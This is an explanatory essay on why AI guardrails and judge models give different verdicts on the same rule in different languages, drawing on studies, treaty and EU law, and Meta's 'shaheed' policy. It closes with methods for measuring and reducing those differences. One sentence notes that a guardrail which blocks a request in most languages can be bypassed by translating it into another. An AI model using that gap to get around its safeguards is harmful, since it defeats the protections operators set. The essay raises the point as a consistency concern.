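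Too little training in some languages best explains the errors about everyday objects, and it probably contributed to the guardrails' trouble with Farsi policies. Models also misunderstood Korean double negatives, which reversed their verdicts. How each developer trained its models explains the differences in refusals between model families better than any feature of the languages does.

Differences in word meaning are a weak explanation for the moral dilemma results, since the question stayed in English throughout. Opinions in Chinese texts and preference training, which teaches a model what kinds of answers people like, could both explain why models were more lenient when told to reason in Chinese. Comparing the same model before and after preference training would help distinguish between these two explanations.

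A single experiment could separate most of the causes for one concept. To test the concept of knowing how, it would need perhaps 40 new stories, half about people who have learned a method but lack the ability, and half about people who have the ability but have not learned a method. Two professionals would translate the stories independently, and bilingual people, randomly assigned to English or Japanese, would judge them. A second question about each story would replace "knows how to" with a description, such as "has learned how it is done".

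The test should use an open model such as Apertus, whose developers publish saved stages of its training. Researchers could then give the model every version 30 times at each stage, including before and after safety and preference training. Flips that matched the bilingual speakers' answers and disappeared with the descriptions would suggest that word meaning was the cause, while flips that occurred with only one of the two translations would suggest that the translator was. If the flips shrank as the model read more Japanese, the likely cause would be too little Japanese training data. If they first appeared after safety or preference training, that training would be the likely cause. A test of moral concepts would also have to state where each story takes place and whose standards apply.

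## Which language's meaning should govern a single specification?

If such an experiment showed that a model's verdict changes between languages because the words differ in meaning, then the model would understand both languages correctly, and more training would not settle which verdict it should give. For example, the ski-hire shop lends skis only to customers who "know how to ski". A customer who has only read a book about skiing qualifies in ordinary Japanese usage but not in English.

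The shop could refuse him in both languages, because the owner wrote the rule in English. It could lend him skis if he asks in Japanese, because Japanese readers of the rule would expect that. Or it could ask what the rule is for. If the owner wants to prevent accidents, only the customer's ability matters, regardless of the word for it in either language.

Mizumoto and colleagues argue that more data can't settle this choice. They ask, without answering, whether cross-lingual consistency or folk-consistency should come first, whether a model should accept that its verdicts differ between languages, and whether all developers should answer these questions the same way.

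### The case for one verdict everywhere

The simplest argument for consistency is fairness. Two customers with the same experience of skiing should get the same answer from the same shop, whichever language they use. Consistency also makes a rule harder to evade. If a guardrail blocks a dangerous request in nine languages but allows it in a tenth, anyone can use a translation app to get around it.

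Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, give the example of a model that answers a British user's question about literature with Shakespeare when asked in English and Cervantes when asked in Spanish. They count the change as a failure to follow instructions because the user is the same person both times.

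One study tested three open models on 391 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in eight languages. Agreement across the languages, measured by a version of Fleiss' kappa that also penalises invalid answers, was 0.31, 0.41 and 0.58. Instructing the models to answer as a person from a particular country raised these figures only to 0.32, 0.42 and 0.62 on average, so the language still influenced the answers when the prompt supplied a nationality.

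This argument works when the question means the same thing in both languages. A British user who asks which author British children read at school should get the same name in English and Spanish. But "Does he know how to ski?" and its Japanese translation may differ slightly in meaning. If so, the same user could get a no in English and a yes in Japanese, and both answers could be true.

Requiring consistency also doesn't settle which verdict a model should give in every language. Resck and colleagues point out that a model that gives a Mexican user the American answer in every language is consistent but ignores who the user is. Someone has to choose the single verdict, and in practice it will often be the English one, because English dominates the training text. Mizumoto and colleagues cite linguists who warn that "right", "wrong" and "altruism" have no precise equivalents in many languages.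 A developer who trained a model to have one concept of wrongness could spread the English concept without deciding to.

### The case for each language's ordinary meaning

People need to know in advance what a rule allows. A customer who has read the shop's rule in Japanese will expect to get his skis. If the chatbot refuses him because of the English wording, it holds him to a rule he has never seen.

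Another argument is that an answer kept consistent across languages may be false in one of them. Mizumoto and colleagues had DeepL and ChatGPT-4o translate English and Japanese sentences about knowing how into the other language and back, and the main phrases were generally preserved. They conclude that a correct translation of a true English sentence can be false in Japanese. On this view, a chatbot that told a Japanese speaker that the customer doesn't know how to ski would be saying something false for the sake of consistency. Philosophers call a dispute in which neither side is mistaken a "faultless disagreement", and Mizumoto and colleagues think developers have not yet considered this possibility.

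The difficulty is that one specification would then contain as many rules as it has languages. The shop's owner could check the English rule but might not know what the Korean one allowed. Speakers of the same language also disagree, so the ordinary Japanese meaning would still surprise many Japanese customers. The owner probably never meant to leave the decision to common usage, either. Someone who wrote the rule after a customer broke a leg would not accept that the beginner who learned from a book may have skis because he asked in Japanese.

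### Doctors are divided

Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a medical question should get the same answer in every language. Respondents could say that the answer should rest on current science regardless of language, or that it should reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with the language.

Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States preferred the same answer everywhere, as did an average of 61% of language technology researchers across the three countries. At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country preferred adapted answers. Of the medical and technical groups, only the German medical professionals differed significantly from an even split.

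Many doctors may think that treatment should follow the guidelines of the patient's country, whatever language the patient writes in. Neither option covers this view, but doctors who hold it would probably choose the first because they agree that language shouldn't matter. Some of the apparent support for one answer everywhere may therefore come from people who want answers to vary by country.

Bui and colleagues found no study that had tested which approach leaves patients better off. Developers can't find out by asking models either. When Bui and colleagues told 11 models to answer as medical professionals, the models chose consistency 84% of the time, while real professionals chose it 54% of the time.

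### Fixing the meaning by purpose

The shop could avoid the dispute by replacing "know how to ski" with "have skied down a beginners' slope without help". English and Japanese speakers would then agree about nearly every customer, because they could check the same facts.

A definition still depends on language because it is made of words. Mizumoto and colleagues raise a related problem for philosophers who want a technical concept of knowing how. If they build it from English usage, someone else can build an equally good one from Japanese usage. The shop, though, has a reason to choose a definition based on ability, because its rule is meant to prevent accidents and a definition based on having read a book wouldn't serve that purpose.

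Definitions also don't cover every case. The owner's wording doesn't cover a customer who snowboards well, so the chatbot has to decide from the rule's purpose. Different models will use that discretion differently, as Han and Kim's judge models did when a client only hinted at an exception. A rule can also have several purposes. The owner may want to protect the skis as well as the customers, or to satisfy an insurance policy that uses the English phrase.

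### How courts read a treaty in several languages

Treaties often have several official texts, and Article 33 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out how to interpret them:

1. Each official text has equal authority, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree that one of them prevails.
2. The reader presumes that a term has the same meaning in every text.
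3. If a comparison reveals a difference, the reader applies the usual methods of interpretation, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words in context, the treaty's purpose and sometimes its drafting history.
4. If the difference remains, the reader adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts, having regard to the treaty's object and purpose.

The International Court of Justice dealt with such a difference in *Elettronica Sicula* (1989), a dispute between the United States and Italy. The English text of their treaty used the broad word "interests", while the Italian text used *diritti reali*, a narrower term for rights in property itself. The court chose the narrower meaning because the English word could also have that meaning, even though it thought the broader reading fitted the treaty's general purpose better.

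The same method would give the ski shop a rule that both languages support, covering customers who have learned how to ski and can also do it. Choosing the overlap makes a permission stricter, as here, but makes a ban more lenient. If a policy bans the sale of "weapons" and the closest word in another language leaves out hunting knives, the overlap would allow the sale of hunting knives in every language.

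Literal translations can hide large differences in meaning. The African refugee convention of 1969 protects people who flee events that seriously disturb public order. The French *ordre public* is a broader concept than the English "public order", and the Arabic term is broader still. The concept a court applies can determine whether someone who flees a drought counts as a refugee.

In *Determining Indeterminacy*, Martino criticises Article 33 for giving "a mere veneer of certainty", partly because it presumes that the texts share one meaning. A company does the same when it assumes that a policy and its translation cover the same cases.

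### A butter coupon in four languages

The European Union treats all its language versions as equally authentic, and its highest court, the Court of Justice, has had to reconcile them for decades. An early example is *Erich Stauder v City of Ulm, Sozialamt* (1969). A European decision let member states sell cheap butter to people on welfare. According to a summary by the German research centre Borders in Motion, the German version required buyers to reveal their names to the seller, while other versions allowed other ways of identifying them. Stauder, who was entitled to the butter, argued that having to give his name violated his fundamental rights.

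The court held in *Erich Stauder v City of Ulm* that nobody could interpret one language version in isolation, because the decision had to apply uniformly in every member state. Readers had to consider its author's intention and aim in light of all four versions. The least restrictive reading was enough to get the butter to the right people, so the court concluded that the decision did not require buyers to give their names.

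In *Srl CILFIT v Ministero Della Sanita* (1982), the Court of Justice held that the language versions of European law are equally authentic and that interpreting a provision involves comparing them. A national court must bear this in mind before treating a point of European law as too obvious to refer to the Court of Justice. In practice, courts don't always compare every version.

Agreement among most language versions doesn't decide which meaning governs either. *Linguistic Comparison within CJEU's Decision-Making* discusses a 2018 judgment in which the court drew no conclusion from the wording that most versions used and relied instead on the purpose and general scheme of the rules. Similarly, a model's most common answer across languages isn't necessarily the right one, since six of eight versions could share a translator's mistake that the other two avoid.

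### How far the comparison with law goes

The legal cases offer a method for specifications with several language versions. The reader compares the versions, looks for a meaning they share, and uses the specification's purpose to choose between them when they conflict. But the law gives the versions equal status for reasons that often don't apply to a company.

*Multilingualism and Multijuralism* distinguishes a strong form of multilingual law, in which every version is equally authentic, from a weak form, in which one version is authentic and the others are official translations. Most company policies resemble the weak form, because one team writes the English text and the translations are meant to reproduce it. When the Japanese version of the ski rule departs from the English one, it is natural to conclude that the translation needs correcting. Treaties are different because each state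 has agreed to a text in its own language and can insist on it.

Often a specification exists in only one language. A developer may write it in English and deploy the model in fifty languages. A court comparing two versions of a text can see that "interests" and *diritti reali* differ, but here the difference appears only when the model applies an English word to a Japanese conversation. The developer's intention is then the best guide, because there is no Japanese text that the user could have relied on.

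Whether a rule is published affects which language's meaning should govern it. *Multilingualism and certainty of law in European Union* describes the *Skoma-Lux* case, in which the Court of Justice held that EU legislation is unenforceable in a member state if it has not been properly published in that state's language. This principle doesn't apply to a company's hidden instructions to its chatbot. But when a platform publishes rules in Arabic and suspends people for breaking them, its users have a similar claim to rely on the Arabic text. Even in EU law, someone who follows one language version can lose because the court prefers the meaning of the others. A company can avoid this by applying the more lenient version until it corrects the text.

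*Multilingualism and Multijuralism* argues that translation makes laws clearer. A translator who has to choose between *siniy* (dark blue) and *goluboy* (light blue) will ask which blues the author meant, and the author can then improve the English rule as well. Companies can make such changes more easily than lawmakers, because a company can rewrite a rule in an afternoon, while treaty parties would need a new agreement.

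### "Martyr" and "shaheed"

For years, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let an English word's meaning govern an Arabic one. Its rules banned praise of people it had designated as dangerous, such as terrorists. The English rules gave the example of calling Timothy McVeigh, the 1995 Oklahoma City bomber, a martyr. The Arabic rules gave the same example and translated "martyr" as *shaheed*.

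Meta (2023) asked the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its moderation, whether it should keep removing every post that used the Arabic word *shaheed* for a designated person, even news reports. Meta explained that it had presumed *shaheed* meant "martyr" and counted it as praise because "martyr" usually has positive connotations in English. It cited an American dictionary for the English word's meaning. Meta's experts and reviewers believed that *shaheed* caused more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms, although the company had not run a statistical analysis.

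*Shaheed* can honour someone who died carrying out an attack. But people also use it for victims of attacks, soldiers and people killed in accidents, and it is a personal name in some Muslim communities. Many other languages have borrowed the word. Reporters in Pakistan use it for designated people whose violent ideology they don't share. Meta's own examples included an Al Jazeera report on a funeral.

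Meta's ban was meant to catch praise, but treating the two words alike did not do this consistently, because the English word reliably signals praise and its translation often doesn't. Meta acknowledged that it might be removing a significant amount of speech not meant as praise, particularly by Arabic speakers.

In *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024), the Oversight Board concluded that the ban was too broad and restricted free expression disproportionately. It advised Meta to stop presuming that the word breaks the rules. Moderators should remove a post that calls a designated person *shaheed* only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent or advocacy to use or carry one, or a reference to an attack that Meta has designated. Even then, the usual exceptions for reporting, neutral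 discussion and condemnation should apply.

| Post that calls a designated person *shaheed* | Meta's old rule | The Board's rule |
|---|---|---|
| News report on his funeral | Remove | Keep |
| Tribute with a photo of him holding a rifle | Remove | Remove |
| News report with the same photo | Remove | Keep |
| Post that celebrates his attack | Remove | Remove |

The Board started from the harm the policy was supposed to prevent. It did not ask Meta to find out what most Arabic speakers mean by *shaheed* and apply that everywhere, since the meaning varies with context. Since December 2023, Meta has defined glorification as defending a designated person's violent or hateful acts as justified, or celebrating them as an achievement. A moderator can apply that definition to a post in Arabic, Urdu or English without deciding which word is the true equivalent of "martyr".

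This approach is harder to enforce than the old rule, which required no judgment about what a user meant. Meta doubted that reviewers could reliably recognise neutral discussion in huge numbers of posts. Meta had also proposed six signals of violence instead of three. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)* (2024), the company tested the Board's version on real posts and agreed in July 2024 to adopt it in full. The Oversight Board counted five of its seven recommendations as fully accepted and two as partly accepted.

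In one of the two recommendations that Meta partly accepted, the Board asked it to publish how well its automated classifiers perform under this policy, in a form that people could compare across languages. Meta said it did not expect to share such figures. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether Meta now enforces the rule as accurately in Arabic as in English. SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Lebanon, called the company's response vague and insufficiently transparent.

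Others thought the Board had gone too far. CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online, warned in *Shaheed* (2024) that the change could promote violent and pro-terror content. It urged Meta to put more resources into enforcing its remaining rules.

The best available measurement doesn't settle that dispute. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) reports an evaluation by the Board's data team, which found that the daily number of posts containing the word and with more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5% after the change. This suggests that the old rule had suppressed a good deal of widely read material, although events in the news may also have contributed to the rise. The figure doesn't separate reporting from praise, so it can't show whether harmful posts also increased.

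### Defined terms, ordinary words and local duties

A developer doesn't have to apply one answer to a whole specification. Different kinds of terms call for different treatment:

| Kind of term | Example | What should settle the verdict | When the verdict should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined in the specification | "Glorification", as Meta defines it | The definition | Not with language or country |
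| Borrowed from ordinary speech | "Knows how to ski", "insulting" | The purpose of the rule | With language, if the rule is about how speakers use or understand words |
| Duty that depends on place | "Give the local emergency number" | The user's location | With country, not with language |

Most of the problems come from words borrowed from ordinary speech. The ski rule is about accidents, so its result shouldn't depend on how speakers of each language use a word. But a rule against insulting users is about how people take what the model writes, so it has to follow local usage. Folk-consistency serves the purpose of that rule, and a model that simply translated the English list of insults into every language would apply it badly.

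Developers' specifications depend heavily on such words. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic wrote that words like "good" and "ethical" have their normal meanings unless it clarifies them further. OpenAI's Model Spec also uses everyday words such as "harm". Relying on normal meaning works well in most cases, but when normal usage differs between languages, it is unclear which language's usage applies. For such a word, the developer could add a few borderline cases with the intended verdicts and the reasons for them. The same cases could then guide the model in Japanese and Arabic, even if the specification hasn't been translated.

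Usage can vary even within one language. In Spain, *coger* is the everyday verb for taking a bus, while in Mexico and Argentina it is a vulgar word for having sex. A filter that applied one standard to all Spanish text would either block Spaniards writing about taking the bus or miss obscenities in Mexican and Argentine text.

Duties that depend on place have even less to do with language. Bui and colleagues give the example of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. American guidelines combine bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten factors. Guidelines in the German-speaking countries use a tool with about fifty factors in addition to bone density, gender and age. An American who lives in Berlin and asks in English about treatment there needs the German guidelines. But an explanation of how a bone drug works is the same in both countries.

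HealthBench's criteria include other American details besides the emergency number. Bui and colleagues describe a chatbot that gave Indian women advice on sexual and reproductive health in local languages. A grader using the criteria marked down the chatbot's dietary advice because it didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States, and rejected its breastfeeding advice because it left out American federal law.

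Conversely, one country can have several languages. A Swiss resident who asks about the notice period for a flat should get the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh, since the same federal law applies. If the model gave Germany's rule in German and France's rule in French, it would be inferring where the user lives from the language of the question.

Often the language of the question is the model's only clue to where the user is. A question in Portuguese about chest pain may come from Brazil, where the ambulance number is 192, or from Portugal, where it is 112. In an emergency, the model can give both numbers and say which country each is for. When the question is less urgent, it can ask where the user lives.

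## What brings verdicts into agreement, and what does it cost?

After deciding what verdict a rule should produce, an operator still has to get the model to give that verdict in every language. The operator can change the wording of the rule, the prompt around it, how several answers are combined, or the model itself. Each change can raise agreement, but some also lower accuracy or erase differences between languages that the operator wanted to keep.

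### Replacing a definition with specific checks

Stating requirements in the affirmative avoids most of the trouble that Korean double negatives caused. A bigger change is to replace a general definition with a list of specific checks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*. They had ten leading models judge 4,750 answers, in 14 languages, to questions about public issues such as migration and gender equality. Native speakers had labelled each answer as expressing acceptable or unacceptable values.

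In one condition, the prompt only defined an acceptable answer as one that upholds a global consensus where there is one, and otherwise stays neutral and covers several mainstream views. In the other, the model first decided whether the issue was settled or contested, then applied seven checks from the annotators' guidelines, including checks for invented facts and insults. An answer that failed any check failed overall.

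Given only the definition, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged 77.1% of the Japanese answers and 60.9% of the German ones, a gap of 16.29 points between its best and worst languages. With the detailed rubric, the gap fell to 10.57 points, between 86.6% in Thai and 76.0% in Vietnamese. With about 350 answers per language, chance alone would produce a gap of 7 or 8 points between the best and worst of 14 languages, even if the model were equally good at all of them.

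Other models benefited less. The gap narrowed for seven of the ten but widened for Qwen 3.5 Plus, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1, and the average across all ten fell only from 16.5 to 14.7 points. A gap can also narrow because a model gets worse in one language. GPT-5.2's gap fell from 26.36 to 15.48 points partly because its accuracy in Spanish dropped from 83% to 68%.

The rubric's main drawback was that it failed many acceptable answers. GPT-5.2 passed 92% of them with the definition but only 37% with the rubric. This is likely when any single check can fail an answer. If each of seven checks wrongly failed 10% of acceptable answers, and the mistakes were independent, 52% of acceptable answers would fail. An operator could let only the most serious checks fail an answer on their own, although Chen and colleagues did not test that.

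Specific checks don't remove the need for local knowledge either. GPT-5.4 gave failing grades to Spanish answers about reproductive rights because they left out opposing views, while the annotators passed them because they considered the matter settled in Spain. The check for missing views applied only to contested issues, so the model apparently erred at the first step, by classifying the issue as contested.

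Each language had its own questions, so these gaps are differences in accuracy and don't measure how often a model gives the same case different verdicts in different languages. All the prompts were in English. The rubric condition also gave the models more steps to reason through, so some of the improvement may come from those steps rather than the more detailed wording.

### Changing the prompt

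Asking judge models for explanations or giving them examples makes them agree more, but the gap between Korean and English rubrics remained. Mehrabi and colleagues tested their four judges in 27 languages with nine ways of prompting, including asking for step-by-step reasoning and giving the judge an expert role.

No method suited every judge. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of method 1.2%, while the particular combination of the two explained another 5.6%. For translations in languages with plenty of training text, the judges' rankings of the methods by score were moderately correlated (a rank correlation of 0.46). For low-resource languages the correlation was 0.04, so whether a prompt helps one judge in Yoruba barely predicts whether it will help another.

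Step-by-step reasoning gave the most even scores across languages. However, Mehrabi and colleagues used it only on tasks for which they had no human scores outside English, so they could not check whether those scores were accurate. Giving the judge a role produced the best average match with human scores, a correlation of 0.48.

### Keeping the rule in English and translating the case

An operator can translate each case into English instead of translating the rule. The judge then applies the same text to every case and works in what is usually its strongest language.

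Translating the text into English first was the worst method for matching human scores in the comparison by Mehrabi and colleagues. When the judges graded translations into African languages directly, under English instructions, their scores correlated with human scores at 0.33 to 0.41. When they first translated the text into English, the correlations fell to between 0.24 and 0.33. But the method is unusually poorly suited to this task, because the judges had to assess the quality of the African-language text, and translating it destroys much of the evidence. Translation would remove much less of what a moderator needs to tell whether a post offers a gun for sale.

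Translating a case into English is fairly safe when the case states the facts, but risky when it contains the word whose meaning differs between the languages. Suppose a customer of the ski shop writes in Japanese that he has read a book about skiing but never tried it. The translation keeps those facts, and the English rule excludes him, as the owner intended. But if he writes only that he "knows how to ski", he may mean that he has read the book, while the English translation makes him sound like an experienced skier, so the chatbot would lend him the skis.

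The method can also impose an English boundary where it doesn't belong. If a translator turns *shaheed* into "martyr", a judge applying an English rule against praise may flag a news report, the mistake Meta used to make. Under a rule against insults, the judge may instead miss a serious insult because it sounds mild in a literal translation.

So the method suits rules that define their terms and have the same purpose everywhere. For rules about how people use words, the judge needs to see the original text.

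### Voting and revising across languages

If a judge gives different verdicts in different languages, an obvious remedy is to ask in several and take the majority. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, compared this with a method in which the judge sees its conflicting verdicts and reconsiders. They tested both on questions with known answers, pairing each question at random with a right or a wrong answer for the judge to mark. The table gives the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on three of their six tests:

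| Method | Cause and effect (XCOPA) | What a pronoun refers to (Wino-X) | How a story ends (XStoryCloze) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | 58.64% | 66.96% | 74.49% |
| Vote across languages | 49.00% | 50.44% | 75.28% |
| Vote across repeats in one language | 59.00% | 67.86% | 74.42% |
| Revision in one language | 60.69% | 68.75% | 75.56% |
| Revision across languages | 63.36% | 72.92% | 78.84% |

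About half the proposed answers were right, so on the first two tests voting across languages did no better than guessing. On the other four, it raised accuracy by about one point.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the average single verdict because it discards correct minority verdicts. Suppose a judge considers ten cases in three languages. It is right in all three languages on five cases, right in only one on four cases, and wrong in all three on the last. Its average accuracy is 19 out of 30, or 63%, but the majority verdict is right on only five cases, or 50%. The judge was right in at least one language on nine of the ten cases, though.

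Fu and Lu found that the share of cases with at least one right verdict rose steadily as they added languages. That is weak evidence by itself. With only two possible verdicts, a judge that guessed at random in four languages would be right at least once in 94% of cases. The useful question is whether the judge can pick out the right verdict, and their method is an attempt to make it do so:

1. The judge translates the case into several languages, usually four.
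2. It judges each version separately and writes a reason for each verdict.
3. The program calculates the share of pairs of versions that received the same verdict. If three of four versions agree, three of the six pairs match, which gives 0.5. The process stops at 0.8, so in practice the verdicts have to be unanimous.
4. If they aren't, the judge receives all the verdicts and reasons and judges the case again, for up to three rounds.

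Revision raised consistency as well as accuracy. Fleiss' kappa across languages went from 0.40 to 0.45 on XCOPA and from 0.22 to 0.39 on Wino-X. Stronger models also became more accurate on XCOPA, with GPT-4.1 rising from 82.8% to 85.4% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 85.5% to 88.6%.

Disagreement seems to help by showing which cases are doubtful. In the first round, the judge changed about 6% of its verdicts when the versions mostly agreed and about 18% when they didn't. The judge can then use the written reasons to decide. Fu and Lu examined the small model's internal activity and found that successful corrections tended to follow reasons that contained concrete evidence for the right answer. A judge that rereads the reasons can adopt a well-supported minority verdict, whereas a vote ignores how good the reasons are.

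But after the third round, consistency kept rising while accuracy fell. The method can also require a dozen or more judgments for a disputed case instead of one.

All the questions had an answer that was right in every language, but a question about how a rule applies may not. If a judge says in Japanese that Tom knows how to ski and says in English that he doesn't, both verdicts may be correct, and further rounds would just remove one of them. For a rule, it may be better to send cases where the verdicts disagree to a person.

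### Training a model on its own consensus

Resck and colleagues changed the model instead, using multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Their method needs no answer key:

1. The model answers the same question in eight languages.
2. The answer that the most languages chose becomes the consensus, provided at least two languages chose it and no other answer tied with it.
3. Each language gets a pair of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The consensus is always the preferred answer. In a language that disagreed, the rejected answer is the one the model actually gave. In a language that agreed, it is another option picked at random.
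4. The researchers drop some questions so that languages that rarely disagree still supply enough corrections.
5. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, a technique called direct preference optimisation. Each batch contains one question in all eight languages.

Suppose a model is asked which sport is most popular, and it answers football in five languages, baseball in two and table tennis in one. It then learns to prefer football to its original answer in the three languages where it answered differently, and to a random alternative in the other five.

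| Model | Agreement before | Agreement after | Cultural knowledge before | Cultural knowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.309 | 0.405 | 62.7% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 | 0.484 | 69.8% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.581 | 0.658 | 72.7% | 71.1% |

Agreement here is measured by the version of Fleiss' kappa that penalises invalid answers, and cultural knowledge by accuracy on questions about the eight countries the researchers paired with the languages. The training raised agreement more than telling the model the user's nationality did. Agreement tended to rise when the models answered in their own words.

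Llama's answers agreed more across languages, but the model lost cultural knowledge and followed a stated nationality less often (43.1% of the time, down from 49.9%). A softer version of the method recovered most of both losses without a significant change in agreement. It gives more weight to languages in which the model is confident and skips questions where the two leading answers are close.

The consensus answers also skewed towards the United States. For Qwen, American answers made up 14.3% of the training targets but only 10.2% of the original model's answers on the test questions. Little of this skew carried over into the trained models, where the share of answers from any one country changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. Resck and colleagues still recommend consistency training only where a stated persona makes clear which culture's answer to give.

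Nobody has shown that this method works for written rules, and a consensus among languages would be an odd basis for deciding how to apply one. If the phrase for "know how" meant the same in most of the eight languages as it does in English, training would move the model's Japanese verdicts towards its English ones, regardless of the rule's purpose. An operator that has already chosen its verdicts could use those as the preferred answers instead, but it would then need labelled cases, which the original method does not.

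### Steering the model's internal activity

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) used it on 1,500 true and false claims in eight languages. For each language, they calculated the shift and rotation that best aligned the model's activity with its activity for the same claims in English. They then applied this correction at up to three layers.

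Each model's score measures how well it separated true claims from false ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across eight models, English scored an average of 0.046 higher than the other languages before the correction and 0.011 higher after it. Llama 3B improved from 0.523 to 0.841 in Arabic. Before the correction, a simple classifier could already read the right answer from the model's activity in Arabic, so the model had much of the information but failed to use it.

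The method needs hundreds of translated claims for each language, and it works by making the model handle other languages more like English. That does no harm when the truth of a claim is the same in every language. With "knows how to ski", the method might also make the model apply the English boundary for the phrase in other languages, though no one has tested this.

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* aimed instead to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would answer them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Telling the model to answer as a person from the relevant background worked best overall. Steering sometimes produced larger shifts, but the results depended heavily on the layer and strength chosen, so a prompt is worth trying first.

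### A test before deployment

Since the same remedy can help one judge and harm another, an operator has to test its own rule on its own model. The short cases by Han and Kim are a good template, because only one sentence changes within each set. For the ski rule, one set could keep the customer's request the same and change only his experience, from a book to a single lesson to ten years of snowboarding. Their study had no human labels, so the operator would have to add them:

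1. Write about 150 clear cases and 50 borderline ones, and have a second translator check the rule and the cases in each language.
2. Ask at least ten native speakers of each language to apply the rule in that language, and keep the cases on which they disagree. Chen and colleagues replaced answers when their annotators could not settle on a label, which here would remove the very cases that matter.
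3. Run the model five times on every case in each language, with the prompt and settings that users will get. For two languages that is 2,000 requests, far fewer than the 7,392 that Han and Kim sent to each model.
4. Compare the majority verdicts between languages to find lasting differences. Then compare single runs, because a user gets only one, and use pairs of runs in the same language as the repeat baseline.

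The operator should set the tolerated flip rate before seeing any results, as Han and Kim did when they published their analysis plan before sending their first request. Clear cases need a strict limit. If none of the 150 clear cases flips, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate for such cases is below 2%. If three flip, that upper limit rises to about 5%.

For borderline cases, the limit has to allow for the repeat baseline. If repeating an identical request changes the verdict in 12% of these cases, the model would exceed a 5% limit even in one language. Changes from block to allow may also need a different limit from changes from allow to block, since wrongly allowing a weapons sale is worse than wrongly blocking a hunting story.

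The human labels help to show what to fix:

| Speakers of the two languages | Model | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with each other | Flips | Check the translation, then change the prompt or the model |
| Agree with each other | Gives the opposite verdict in both languages | Correct the shared mistake, which a flip rate would miss |
| Disagree with each other | Flips as they do | Define the term by the rule's purpose |
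| Disagree with each other | Gives one verdict | Check that it is the intended one, and correct the version that misleads its readers |
| Are divided within each language | Flips or varies between runs | Add the case and its verdict to the rule, or send such cases to a person |

The operator should repeat the test after changing the rule, the prompt or the model. A newer model can be worse in some languages. With the detailed rubric, Claude Opus 4.5 was right about 84% of the Urdu answers in the study by Chen and colleagues, and its successor, Opus 4.6, was right about 75%.
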